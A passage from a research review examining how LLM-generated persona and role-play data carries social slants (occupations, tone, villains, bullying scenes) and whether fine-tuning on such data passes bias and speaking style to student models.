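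The prompts named no country, so no single Western answer is an error, but a Western default becomes one if a developer uses the answers for a cast meant to come from all over the world. Both studies also tested only models from American companies. Li and colleagues' political study is better evidence that models from different countries share a slant, because it included the Chinese Qwen and the French Mistral.

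### Good jobs and good manners

Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, tested eight models from OpenAI, Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They first asked each model to invent at least 1,100 roles for people in a chatroom. They sorted the roles by occupation and compared them with the International Labour Organization's estimates of world employment in 2023. They also counted how often these occupations' names appear in Google Books, as a rough guide to the text models learn from.

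| Occupations | World workforce | Roles the models invented | Mentions in Google Books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 10.4% | 26.6% to 62.2% | 52.2% |
| Managers | 3.5% | Up to 13.5% | 13.6% |
| Farm, forestry, fishery and unskilled workers | 40.2% | 0.7% to 6.4% | 1.7% |

The world workforce is a harsh comparison, because a model that writes in English probably describes people in richer countries, where professionals are more common and farm labourers rarer. Comparing the personas with the workforce of one such country would narrow the gap. Still, a student model needs examples of farmhands to learn to play them, and they were nearly absent from all eight models' output.

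The models may have learned this skew from books. Doctors and lawyers appear in Google Books far more often than fruit pickers, and the models' choices of occupation resemble those counts more than they resemble the workforce. The resemblance doesn't prove that books are the cause, and Google Books is only a stand-in for the models' real training data.

Next, Bian and colleagues had the models hold conversations in these roles and in roles that people had written. They compared about 179,000 generated lines with 320,000 human ones from PersonaChat and TopicalChat, two collections of online chats between paid strangers. On an automatic sentiment measure, every model's lines scored as more positive than the human ones, except that OpenAI's o3 matched the people in TopicalChat. The generated lines also contained fewer words of disagreement and negation. Paid strangers have reasons to be polite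 to each other, so ordinary conversation would probably show a larger gap.

The generated conversations were also repetitive. Consecutive lines were closer in meaning than in human chat, and the opening topic lasted longer. In one example, somebody mentioned a park in the first line and everyone then talked about picnics and relaxing there. In chatrooms run with Llama 3.1 8B, the already cheerful tone grew steadily more positive as the number of participants rose from five to 32. Consecutive lines were less alike when humans wrote the roles than when models did, so a slant in the personas can carry over into the dialogue.

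The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-Reasoner, which work through a problem before they answer, came closer to people in tone and in how readily they changed the subject. Bian and colleagues suggest that other chat models are too agreeable because of preference training, a stage after supervised fine-tuning in which a model learns to produce answers that raters prefer. They found that in two public collections of such ratings, PRISM and UltraFeedback, the preferred answers were more positive than the rejected ones and closer in meaning to the prompt. A model trained on these ratings could well become cheerful and slow to change the subject, but they acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. Establishing a cause would require comparing the same model before and after preference training, as another team has since done for villain characters.

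### Villains

*Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can play characters who are not nice. It used 800 characters from CoSER, the dataset of dialogue from novels, with 200 at each of four moral levels: paragons such as Jean Valjean, flawed but good people, egoists, and villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the levels. Each model under test received a character profile, a scene, and an instruction to perform as an expert actor.

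A judge model then listed every departure from the character and gave it between 1 and 5 penalty points. The score for character fidelity was

*S* = 5 − 0.5*D* − 0.1*D*ₘ + 0.15*T*

where *D* is the total of the penalty points, *D*ₘ is the largest single penalty and *T* is the number of turns the character speaks. Suppose the judge finds two lapses, worth 2 and 3 points, in a scene where the character speaks six times. The score is then 5 − 2.5 − 0.3 + 0.9 = 3.1.

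| Moral level | Mean score | Change from the level above |
|---|---|---|
| Paragons | 3.21 | |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 | −0.07 |
| Egoists | 2.71 | −0.43 |
| Villains | 2.62 | −0.09 |

Most of the loss comes with the step from good characters to selfish ones, well before outright evil. The drop at that step ranged from 0.24 for DeepSeek-V3.1 in its reasoning mode to 0.65 for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. General chatbot quality didn't help much with playing villains. Claude Opus 4.1 tied for second in a popular chatbot ranking but came 16th of 18 as a villain. GLM-4.6, from the Chinese company Z.ai, came first with 2.96. Reasoning made no real difference here, although it was associated with a more human tone in Bian and colleagues' chatrooms. Models with both modes scored 2.59 as villains without reasoning and 2.57 with it.

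Language models can make villains too openly aggressive as well as too gentle. In one scene from a fantasy novel, two rulers try to outwit each other. Claude Opus 4.1 rewrote it as a shouting match with shoving and threats, while GLM-4.6 kept it a contest of sly provocations. A student model trained on Claude's version would practice playing an angry villain but not a deceitful one.

Yi and colleagues blame safety training, arguing that deceit and selfishness conflict with what developers train models to be. Their breakdown by trait only partly supports this. Among villains, hypocritical and deceitful characters had the highest penalties, at about 3.55. But loyal paragons had a higher penalty (3.43) than cruel villains (3.33), and safety training doesn't discourage loyalty.

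The drop may also come partly from the scoring. Each turn earns 0.15 points, so a character with three fewer turns scores 0.45 lower even without making a mistake, which is more than the largest step in the table. If models give egoists and villains fewer turns, part of the drop comes from length. The judge model might also favour decent behaviour and mark villains down for behaving badly.

In *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026) used a different scoring system and dealt with the doubt about the judge. They wrote 211 profiles to one template, about half of them of immoral characters, and tested five open-weight models. All five did worse with immoral characters. In three-speaker scenes, for example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 44.8 when the cast was mostly moral and 35.6 when it was mostly immoral.

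They also rewrote profiles to reverse a character's morality. With Qwen3-235B, making moral characters immoral lowered scores by 22.2 points, but making immoral ones moral raised them by only 3.5. This may be because any rewriting makes a profile harder to play. If immorality lowers the score by *m* points and rewriting lowers it by *c* in either direction, then *m* + *c* = 22.2 and *m* − *c* = 3.5, so immorality accounts for about 12.8 points and rewriting for about 9.4.

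The most useful comparison was between two versions of OLMo 3.1 32B, whose makers publish its intermediate stages. One version had finished supervised fine-tuning, and the other had gone on to preference training. The gap between moral and immoral casts was 4.5 points in the first version and 7.6 in the second. On character fidelity alone, the immoral casts fell from 13.4 to 7.0, while the moral ones rose slightly, from 15.9 to 16.7. Preference training therefore widened the gap but didn't create all of it. Jun and colleagues suggest that manipulation and conflict may be harder to write.

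The weakness with villains is probably real, though its exact size depends on the scoring. GPT-4o was the judge in all these tests. If the low scores came only from GPT-4o penalising bad behaviour, strengthening the immoral parts of a character should have lowered them further. When Jun and colleagues did this during generation, the fidelity score for Qwen3-8B's immoral casts rose from 6.4 to 14.4. Human raters saw the same gap between moral and immoral characters.

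### Bullies, victims and friends

In a bullying scene, the victim and the onlookers have to be as believable as the bully. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) compares generated group chats about bullying with ten chats by real teenagers, who were also role-playing, using parts and a scenario that researchers had given them. GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and xAI's Grok-2 each wrote 40 chats from the same four scenarios. The prompt explained that the chats were for cyberbullying research and allowed abusive language. If a model refused, the researchers asked again.

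Three experts read excerpts of 20 messages without knowing who had written them. They found bullying in every excerpt from the teenagers, Grok-2 and Llama, but in only two-thirds of those from GPT-4o. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that about a third of GPT-4o's conversations contain no identifiable bullying. That estimate is based on 24 excerpts from eight conversations, and a chat may contain bullying outside the excerpt. However, automatic measurements of all 40 chats also suggest that GPT-4o's contain less bullying, with much less swearing and abuse than the teenagers produced.

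Grok-2 had the opposite problem. Its bullies swore 37.6 times per hundred words or word fragments, compared with 8.7 for the teenagers, and it wrote too many sexist insults. Llama's bullies swore about as much as the real ones (8.9), but its characters were less distinct, and its bullies' friends were much milder than those in the real chats.

Kazemi and colleagues stress that the distortions depend on the model, but their figures for the victims and the victims' friends show all three models making the same mistakes.

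| Measure | Teenagers | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' use of "I" and similar words | 7.6% | 11.0% | 13.0% | 9.7% |
| Victims' use of "you" and similar words | 5.7% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| Friends' messages that apologise or defend | 24.7% | 71.0% | 99.1% | 80.7% |
| Friends' messages with humour | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Real victims talked back to their bullies and their friends sometimes joked, while generated victims talked more about themselves and their friends almost only defended them. A GPT model labelled the humour and defence, and there were only ten real chats, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But all three generators differ from the teenagers in the same direction on every row. A developer who looked only at the swearing might choose Llama as the most realistic source and still train a student model to play victims who never talk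 back.

### Which faults are shared?

The table groups these slants as shared or model-specific. A slant counts as shared when all or nearly all models in a study err in the same direction.

| Slant | Shared or model-specific | Variation between models |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that move left as models add detail | Shared | Yi-34B leans right |
| Young, white, urban Americans | Shared among the American models tested | 35% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's people were Asian |
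| Gender and religion of invented people | Model-specific | From no women to 91% |
| Non-binary identity tied to antisocial traits | Model-specific | GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only |
| Too many professionals, too few manual workers | Shared | Professionals from 27% to 62% |
| Cheerful tone and little disagreement | Shared | Weaker in reasoning models |
| Unconvincing egoists and villains | Shared | Drop at egoists from 0.24 to 0.65 |
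| Amount of abuse in bullying scenes | Model-specific | GPT-4o too mild, Grok-2 too harsh |
| Victims who don't talk back | Shared by all three models tested | Strongest in Grok-2 |

No model in the study gets the proportion of professionals right, but the size of the error varies a lot. A developer who switches from the model with 62% professionals to the one with 27% removes a large part of the excess.

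Some of these slants may be deliberate. A company has good reasons to stop its model from writing convincing abuse between teenagers, and such a policy may explain why GPT-4o writes mild bullies. The text is still an inaccurate picture of bullying, and a model trained on it may play bullies too mildly. Some developers will want that in a product for children, but it would be a defect in a program that trains teachers to recognise bullying.

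The origin of a slant also affects whether a student model can inherit it. If the preference for professionals comes from books, the student probably has it already. A slant that comes from preference training may be new to the student, because students differ in how much of that training they have had. LLaMA 7B, the student in Character-LLM, had no preference training before it learned from scenes written by gpt-3.5-turbo, so those scenes could have made it more agreeable.

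## Does fine-tuning on generated text pass on social bias?

Fine-tuning on generated text can change a model's social bias, but the change doesn't always follow the generator's own slant. The most detailed evidence comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, a different team from the one that simulated elections with personas. They mixed generated text with human text in varying proportions and compared the resulting models with one that had learned from human text alone. They call the share of generated text the bias ratio,

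γ = |Dₐ| / |D|

where |Dₐ| is the number of generated examples and |D| is the total. They set it at 0, 5, 10, 20 or 50%.

The gender experiment used 3,600 biographies, 600 for each of six professions: architect, dentist, nurse, painter, professor and software engineer. The human biographies came from BiasinBios, a collection of real biographies from the web, and half were about men. The culture experiment used 2,833 examples based on international opinion surveys and covered Arabic, Chinese, Portuguese and Spanish culture. In the main runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, wrote the generated text and was then fine-tuned on it.

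Li and colleagues induced six types of bias through the wording of their requests. A contextual request describes one person, while a contrastive request makes the model choose between two. A single request mentions one characteristic, such as gender, and an intersectional request combines several. An explicit request states these characteristics, whereas an implicit one gives only a name from which the model must infer them.

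| Type of bias | Whose biography the model has to write |
|---|---|
| Contextual, single, explicit | A female dentist |
| Contextual, intersectional, explicit | A 40-year-old male professor influenced by Portuguese culture |
| Contextual, implicit | A person called João |
| Contrastive, single, explicit | The outstanding one of a man and a woman who are dentists at the same clinic |
| Contrastive, intersectional, explicit | The outstanding one of two software engineers: a woman of 20 with an Arabic cultural background and a man of 40 with a Chinese one |
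| Contrastive, implicit | The outstanding one of Fatima and Carlos, nurses at the same hospital |

A seventh, neutral request was only for a person's biography, such as a nurse's. The culture experiment used the same six patterns with survey questions. In the simplest pattern, Llama had to answer as a person influenced by Spanish culture and say whether making their parents proud was a main goal in life.

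### Accuracy, pay and hiring

Li and colleagues tested for gender bias in three ways. Each model had to name the profession of the person described in each of 1,800 human-written biographies, half of them about men. It also recommended salaries for the people in 60 biographies per profession. Finally, 60 times per profession, it chose whom to hire from a list of eight names, all described as candidates with similar qualifications.

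Fine-tuning on generated biographies made the models more accurate on men and less accurate on women, at every bias ratio and for every type of bias. Recommended salaries rose for both sexes, but more for men, so the pay gap widened for every type of bias except contrastive implicit bias. The probability of such a difference arising by chance was about 10⁻¹⁴ for accuracy and 0.005 for pay, so the gaps are probably real, but these probabilities don't measure their size.

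After training on generated biographies, the models in the hiring test chose Spanish names more often, especially Spanish men's names, and Arabic names less often. The neutral biographies, which were generated from plain requests, produced the largest disparities in this test. This matters for role-play because a developer who wants profiles of nurses and professors normally makes the same kind of request.

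Li and colleagues rank contrastive explicit bias and contextual implicit bias as the most harmful overall. The ranking of contextual implicit bias is hard to interpret because their printed prompt for it gives a name but no profession. Some of these biographies may therefore fit their job labels poorly, which would lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to bias.

The culture experiments used 16 public test sets with 16,980 examples in all. On tasks only loosely related to bias, such as detecting spam or offensive language, a bias ratio of 10% or 20% generally improved results for all four cultures, and Spanish results improved even at 50%. On tasks about prejudice itself, such as detecting misogyny or homophobia, results fell even at low ratios and kept falling as the ratio rose. A developer who checked only the loosely related tasks would conclude that the generated data had helped.

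The models also wrote stories about characters with names from each culture. Negative adjectives became less common for Spanish characters at every bias ratio and more common for Arabic characters at ratios of 20% and 50%. This story task is the closest the study comes to role-play, since it measures how a model portrays an invented person.

### The opposite result with GPT-4o-mini

Li and colleagues then ran a much larger test with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They started with 89,600 human-written biographies from seven professions, split equally between men and women, and replaced half of them with generated ones. This time, recommended pay fell for men and rose for women. The share of men among the chosen candidates fell for every type of bias.

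They suggest that GPT-4o-mini learned during alignment training to favour groups that employers have historically neglected, and that the biographies it wrote strengthened this tendency. The explanation is plausible but untested. The larger run used a different model, a different number of professions and about 25 times as much data, so any of these could have contributed.

In further runs on four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuning on generated biographies raised men's pay more than women's and reduced the share of women hired. The pay gap generally grew with model size. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model trained on the output of DeepSeek's R1, moved in women's favour on both tests. It is within the size range of the Qwen3 models, so its training is a more likely reason for the difference than its size. A developer therefore can't assume that generated data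 will push a student model towards the familiar stereotypes. It may push the model the other way, which is still a bias if equally qualified people receive different salaries.

### Why did accuracy fall for women?

Li and colleagues propose that three mismatches cause the harm: between the model's values and people's, between groups in the generated data, and between generated and human text. The mismatch between groups is the easiest to check, because counting the men and women in the biographies should reveal it.

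When Llama received the neutral request, it wrote more biographies of women than of men for every profession except architect. The model fine-tuned on these biographies still became worse at recognising women's professions, when it should have become better if only the number of examples mattered. Balancing the number of male and female characters in a role-play dataset may therefore do little to reduce this kind of harm.

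The content of the generated biographies may be the cause. If Llama's female software engineers all resemble one another, a model trained on them might fail to recognise real women who differ from them. Li and colleagues show that generated and human-written biographies mostly occupy different regions of the model's internal representation. But a difference in length or style would also separate them, so this isn't evidence that the model learned too narrow a range of women in particular. A better test would keep the numbers of men and women equal and replace only the women's biographies with human-written ones.

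The loss of human text could also explain part of the result. The training set stayed at 3,600 biographies, so at a bias ratio of 50% the model had half as many human biographies as the control. Training another copy on only the remaining 1,800 human biographies would show how much of the damage comes from losing the other half. This loss can't easily explain why accuracy on men rose, though, because the model also lost human biographies of men.

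The proposed mismatch in values has more direct support. Llama's answers to the survey questions differed from those of real respondents, more so for Arabic and Chinese culture than for Portuguese and Spanish. The training data therefore contained errors about what people in these cultures think. Li and colleagues did not show that correcting those answers removes the harm.

### Three remedies

The simplest remedy tested was to precede each generated text with a warning that it might contain bias. This worked best on simple tasks. It recovered much of the lost accuracy on women's biographies and narrowed the pay gap for several types of bias, but in the hiring test it helped only slightly, at a bias ratio of 5%. With contrastive single explicit bias at the same ratio, the warning may even have drawn the model's attention to the contrast between the sexes.

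They also tried masking, which replaces names and cultural labels with a blank marker and turns "he" and "she" into "they". Masking helped most at a ratio of 5% and where the request stated the bias openly. It was the weakest of the three against gender bias, probably because a biography can suggest a person's gender in many ways besides pronouns. A more basic drawback for role-play is that a developer can't mask details in the student's training data that are part of the character, such as Maureen Tully being a woman from Cork.

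The remaining remedy changes the training itself. It adds to the ordinary loss the term

L_align = (E₀[φ] − Eₐ[φ])²

where φ is the model's internal representation of an example, E₀ is its average over the human examples and Eₐ its average over the generated ones. The term is smallest when the two averages coincide. This worked best in the hiring test, at ratios of up to 20%, and in nearly all the pay tests. At 50% some types of bias still left the model worse off than the control.

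However, matching averages is a weak requirement. Suppose half of the human biographies score 0 on some feature and half score 10, while all the generated ones score 5. The averages match, so the added term is zero, even though the generated biographies have no variety on that feature. The method also needs human text for comparison, which may not exist for an invented character.

None of the three remedies worked well on the culture tasks when the generated examples used the same survey questions as the human ones and only the answers differed. This is discouraging because slanted dialogue often differs from good dialogue only in what the character thinks. The statistical evidence for the remedies is also weak. The p-values were 0.036 for the warning, 0.049 for masking and 0.022 for the added loss, while a standard correction for testing three remedies would require a value below 0.017.

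### Does the bias grow over repeated rounds?

When Li and colleagues repeated the training for several rounds, using neutral generated biographies each time, the damage increased. Recommended pay rose for men and fell for women, and the models chose Arabic candidates less and less often. Accuracy eventually fell for men too.

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, ran a similar test with a clearer control. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, on 27,752 human biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote new biographies by continuing the first 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each human one, so about half of the resulting text was still human. In one version, each round of training started from the same model, and in the other, it started from the previous round's model.

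Their measure of bias compares how often the model picks the right profession for men's and women's biographies. It combines the differences across all professions, and zero means equal treatment. The table also gives scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test on which random guessing scores about 25%.

| Round | Gender gap, restarting | MMLU, restarting | Gender gap, continuing | MMLU, continuing |
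|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (human text) | 13.2 | 42.1% | 13.2 | 42.1% |
| 1 | 17.5 | 42.2% | 15.8 | 42.0% |
| 2 | 17.4 | 40.3% | 15.4 | 39.5% |
| 3 | 14.2 | 39.9% | 15.9 | 35.5% |
| 4 | 18.3 | 39.3% | 20.4 | 33.8% |
| 5 | 17.9 | 39.1% | 19.4 | 32.1% |

The models that kept training on human biographies stayed at a gap of about 11 to 13. Proskurina and colleagues also had Qwen write biographies from a few examples instead of an opening, again in both versions. The gap rises and falls between rounds, but all twenty models trained on generated text had a larger gap than the starting model's 13.2, so the effect is unlikely to be noise.

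They conclude that bias rises before a model's general performance falls. The restarting version supports this well, since after one round the gap grew by 4.3 points while the MMLU score barely changed. But when training continued across rounds, knowledge also declined, and in the version with example biographies the gap shrank again after round 2 as the model neared guessing level. They also cite falling perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, as a sign of continued improvement, but they measured it on each round's own training data, so the fall may only mean that the generated text was becoming more predictable.

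Political slant can grow in the same way. In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 news articles, divided equally between left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets. A separate classifier judged 47% of GPT-2's articles right-leaning before this training and 54% after it. They then trained each new model on articles written by the previous one, and the right-leaning share peaked at 68% in the sixth round.

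The way the articles were generated probably explains part of that growth. GPT-2 always produced its most probable next word, which is the extreme case of the low-temperature sampling that turns a moderate slant into a strong one. The later articles were also repetitive and increasingly incoherent, so it is unclear how meaningful the classifier's political labels are for them.

Keeping 10% of the human articles in every round reduced the right-leaning share to 42% by round ten. When the experiment began with only centrist articles, the same remedy failed, and the centrist share rose from 73% to 88%. Human text can keep a model near its starting point, but the human articles that Wang and colleagues kept in that run were all centrist, so they couldn't supply other views.

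Runaway growth seems less likely in newer models. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, gave models one of seven traits, including superstitious optimism and contempt for humanity, and repeatedly trained new copies on their predecessors' output. With supervised fine-tuning, the traits usually stayed level or faded. In one set-up, the optimistic trait grew from 24 initial examples but nearly disappeared with 26. When the models learned from free-form documents instead of conversations, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Models whose traits grew usually became less coherent, and one optimistic model ended up writing little except lucky emojis.

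Traits grew reliably only when Roe and colleagues used preference training and started each round from the previous round's model. The traits weren't biases about social groups, so these results don't directly contradict the gender findings. They also fit the restarting version of Proskurina and colleagues' experiment, where the gap rose once and then showed no steady trend. Some traits stayed level for twenty rounds, but they still passed from one model to the next each time. For a role-play developer who trains a single student, the first transfer matters more than later growth.

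### When another model writes the text

The study by Li and colleagues has three limits as evidence about role-play. The models learned mostly from their own text, whereas role-play developers usually take dialogue from a stronger model. The researchers induced most of the bias with special prompts. The tests involved job labels, salaries and short stories, and none involved characters in conversation. Other experiments address the first limit.

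Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, paired each of two generators with each of three students. The generators answered 52,000 general instructions that were not specifically about social groups. Fine-tuning on the answers changed the students' overall scores on social-bias tests by as much as 36%. The largest individual change was in LLaMA 2 13B's bias score on disability, which rose from 7.7% to 13.9% after the model was fine-tuned on answers from the smaller LLaMA 2 7B.

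However, some students became less biased after learning from a generator that was more biased than they were. Toxic language increased by at least 8% in five of the six students, including some that had learned from their own output. Shimabucoro and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning made the students forget earlier safety training. They compared each student only with itself before fine-tuning, so they can't isolate the generator's influence.

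*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models trained on a reasoning model's output with ordinary instruction-trained models. The models trained on reasoning output gave stereotyped answers to 10.5% of harmless prompts, compared with 4.9% for the instruction-trained models. The rates of toxic answers were much closer, at 20.3% and 17.7%. The increase in stereotyping could have come from the model that generated the training data, but learning to reason might also have weakened the effects of those models' earlier training.

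Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, provide stronger evidence that students copy a generator's opinions. They used American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, have different most common answers. They made pairs of generators from copies of Llama-3.1-8B, with one leaning towards each group. They made similar pairs for education and religion.

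Both generators in a pair then answered 5,000 questions from a standard test of common sense, general knowledge or school mathematics. None of these questions asked for an opinion. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned small Llama, Qwen and OLMo models on the answers and gave them the survey. To score a student, they counted the answers that matched each group's most common answer and calculated

Agr = *n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂)

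where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the counts for the two groups. A student that agreed with Democrats on 110 questions and Republicans on 90 (invented numbers) would score 0.55. If its counterpart, trained on the other generator's answers, scored 0.48, the gap between them would be 0.07.

The gap was in the expected direction for every group of students, type of opinion and kind of test question. Because the two students in a pair differed only in which generator had answered their training questions, the experiment comes close to the comparison needed to show inheritance. It extends Tang and Yen's finding about willingness to accept harm to political and religious opinions, though in both studies the researchers had deliberately made the generators differ. Ordinary generators probably differ less, but role-play dialogue often states opinions openly, which gives a student more to copy than answers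 to mathematics questions do.

Liu and colleagues also trained models on data that did contain opinions, varying the share of answers from one group from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. When the models answered directly, they exaggerated whichever opinion was in the majority. They still did this when the researchers used the full probabilities of the answers instead of only the most likely one, so low-temperature sampling doesn't fully explain the exaggeration. The models stayed much closer to the proportions in the data when they reasoned before answering.

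A further round of supervised fine-tuning could undo the slant. Eleven versions of Llama initially gave anywhere from almost no Democratic answers to almost only Democratic ones, and fine-tuning on new data with 40% to 60% Democratic answers brought them all back to an even balance. Preference training on a balanced set left most of the old slant in place. These corrections covered the same questions that the researchers later tested in different words, so a developer would first have to know which opinions the student model had picked up. Standard social-bias tests may not reveal those opinions, since their scores did not consistently change when the models' opinions did.

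## Do role-play models come to resemble the model that wrote their dialogue?

Role-play models probably do come to resemble the model that wrote their dialogue in how they speak. The main evidence comes from OpenCharacter, in which Wang and colleagues trained copies of the same student models on dialogue from two different generators. The generator that was better at speaking in character produced students that were better at it too, and data from the weaker one made a student worse than it had been before training. Wang and colleagues don't claim this pattern. They were looking for the best way to train a role-play model, and the pattern appears only when certain rows of their results are compared.

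### How OpenCharacter made its data

GPT-4o first wrote the character profiles. Wang and colleagues then took 102,084 questions from three public collections to serve as the users' side of the dialogue, and gave each question to three characters picked at random. The LIMA collection has answers from people, Alpaca has answers from ChatGPT, and PH-Instruct has none.

A generator wrote the characters' replies in one of two ways. In rewriting, it put an existing answer into the character's voice. In generation, it received only the question and answered as the character would. If a user asks Maureen, the nurse who restores radios, how to get rust off a bicycle chain, a rewritten reply keeps the existing answer's advice and changes only how Maureen delivers it. In a generated reply, the generator supplies both the advice and the delivery.

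GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct each wrote sets of replies. The student models trained on these replies were two versions of the much smaller LLaMA-3-8B: the base version, which had only learned to continue text, and the instruct version, which Meta had already trained to answer questions and follow requests.

Wang and colleagues tested the students on PersonaGym, in which a model speaks as each of 200 personas and a judge model scores its answers from 1 to 5 on five measures. *MOA* (2025) defines one measure, linguistic habits, as whether jargon, sentence structure and tone suit the persona. Another, toxicity control, covers replies to provocative questions on topics sensitive for the persona, and less toxic replies score higher. The other three measures concern the persona's actions, the reasons it gives for them, and its consistency. To save money, Wang and colleagues made most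 of their comparisons on 1,000 of the 10,000 questions.

### Four matched pairs

Each of the first four rows below compares two students that had the same starting model, question collections and training method, and differed only in which model generated the replies. "Speech" is the score for linguistic habits.

| Student and method | Speech, GPT-4o data | Speech, LLaMA data | Toxicity control, GPT-4o data | Toxicity control, LLaMA data |
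|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, rewriting | 3.58 | 3.81 | 4.94 | 4.88 |
| Base, generation | 3.68 | 4.18 | 4.98 | 4.86 |
| Instruct, rewriting | 3.77 | 4.05 | 4.96 | 4.92 |
| Instruct, generation | 3.89 | 4.31 | 4.97 | 4.88 |
| The generators themselves | 3.69 | 4.38 | 4.96 | 4.75 |

LLaMA-3-70B scored higher than GPT-4o on speech, and in all four pairs the student trained on LLaMA-3-70B's dialogue also scored higher than the one trained on GPT-4o's. GPT-4o and its students scored higher on toxicity control.

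The two generators are 0.69 points apart on speech. The students trained on rewritten replies differ by 0.23 and 0.28 points, or 33% and 41% of that gap, while those trained on generated replies differ by 0.50 and 0.42 points, or 72% and 61%. Generation may pass on more of the generator's voice because there is no existing answer to preserve, but the two methods also used different questions in these comparisons. For LLaMA, generation still had the larger effect when both methods used the same LIMA and Alpaca questions. The instruct student scored 4.05 after training on LLaMA's rewritten replies and 4.28 after training on its generated ones, which is closer to LLaMA's own 4.38.

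The instruct student scored 4.05 on speech before this training and 3.77 or 3.89 after training on GPT-4o's data, so thousands of examples of in-character dialogue made it worse at talking in character. By the definition of inheritance used here, the student inherited a fault in character fidelity from its generator. The before-and-after comparison is slightly inexact because the model was tested with PersonaGym's standard prompt before training and with OpenCharacter's afterward. The comparison between generators doesn't have this problem.

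### How well does the comparison hold up?

The speech gaps are too large to be explained by which personas happened to be in the test. Judging by the published spread of scores across the 200 personas, they are roughly three to seven times the size of a typical chance difference. The toxicity gaps are much weaker, and only one of the four would be statistically significant by itself. Neither calculation accounts for random variation between training runs, because the tables give no results for repeated runs.

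Wang and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for their overall scores, which is that LLaMA is just the better teacher. LLaMA's data gave the better average in three of the four pairs, and they point out that LLaMA also beats GPT-4o on the benchmark as a whole. But a better teacher should also help with toxicity control, where the order is reversed. The speech score also doesn't simply rise with general skill at role-play. *PsyAgent* (2026), which builds characters from psychological models, reports that its method raised every tested model's action and consistency scores, while speech scores changed little, rising for some models and falling for others.

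On the three remaining measures, the generators score within 0.1 of each other, and their students don't reliably rank in the same order. For example, LLaMA scores slightly higher than GPT-4o on persona consistency, but none of LLaMA's students scores higher than GPT-4o's students. Differences this small may simply not pass from generator to student. The evidence for resemblance therefore comes from two of the five measures, and mostly from one.

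GPT-4o was also the only judge. PersonaGym normally uses LLaMA-3-70B as a second judge, but Wang and colleagues dropped it because the test often exceeded its input limit. Bias towards GPT-4o's students would have raised their speech scores, which were still lower, so any such bias means the real gap is larger than the measured one. On toxicity, the same bias would produce a small lead like the one GPT-4o's students have.

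Another problem with the toxicity scores is that copying alone would not explain them. LLaMA-3-70B scored 4.75, but its students in the table scored higher, between 4.86 and 4.92. On all 10,000 questions, the final OpenCharacter model scored 4.78, while LLaMA-3-70B, which wrote its training replies, scored 4.59. The students' prompt included an instruction to be "helpful and harmless", which may explain the improvement. LLaMA may also have had few occasions to write anything toxic when answering the training questions.

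The shared model family is harder to rule out as an explanation. LLaMA-3-70B and the students come from the same company and the same series, and the instruct student's speech was already closer to LLaMA-3-70B's than to GPT-4o's. Dialogue from a related model may be easier to learn from. A third generator that came from another company and scored well on speech would settle this. If its students also rose above 4.05, the shared family would not be needed to explain the result.

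The comparison can't detect social bias. PersonaGym scores the quality of a performance, and *Beyond Recall* (2026) describes it as a test of surface presentation, on which GPT-4.1 and LLaMA-3-8B tied despite a large difference in ability. The comparison would also miss any slant in the profiles, because GPT-4o wrote them for both sides of every pair. If GPT-4o made nearly every nurse a woman, for example, all eight student models trained on profiles with that slant.

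### Phrases, names and sentence patterns

Studies of phrasing show what a student model sounds like, which a speech score of 3.77 does not, but most involve stories or general questions rather than characters in conversation.

Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, measured how much more often language models use a phrase than people do. For a phrase *p*, they calculated

ρ(*p*) = *f*_model(*p*) / *f*_human(*p*)

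where each *f* is the phrase's frequency in one kind of text. In 2,000 pieces of creative writing by Google's gemma-3-12b, the name Elara was 85,513 times as common as in human text. That figure exaggerates the problem, since the comparison for single words was a general word-frequency list, in which an unusual name hardly occurs. For phrases they used human fiction, and the three words "heart hammered ribs" (they had removed the small words in between) were still 1,192 times too common. Another model, Mistral Small 3.1, used "eyes never leaving" 102 times in answer to 96 writing prompts.

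Language models share many of these habits. Paech and colleagues listed the most overused words and phrases of 67 models. "Flickered" was on 98.5% of the word lists, and a voice "barely above a whisper", in shortened form, was on 68.7% of the phrase lists. A student that makes all its characters whisper could therefore have learned the habit from many different models. But the lists also cluster by model family, so each family has a recognisable set of overused expressions that a student could inherit.

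In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this by having a Llama model and a Gemma model answer the same prompts, then fine-tuning a copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on each set of answers. A classifier, a program that sorts texts into categories, could tell which copy had written a new answer 98.9% of the time. They also fine-tuned a Llama model and a Gemma model on the same ChatGPT dialogues. The classifier's accuracy at telling these two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, when guessing would give 50%.

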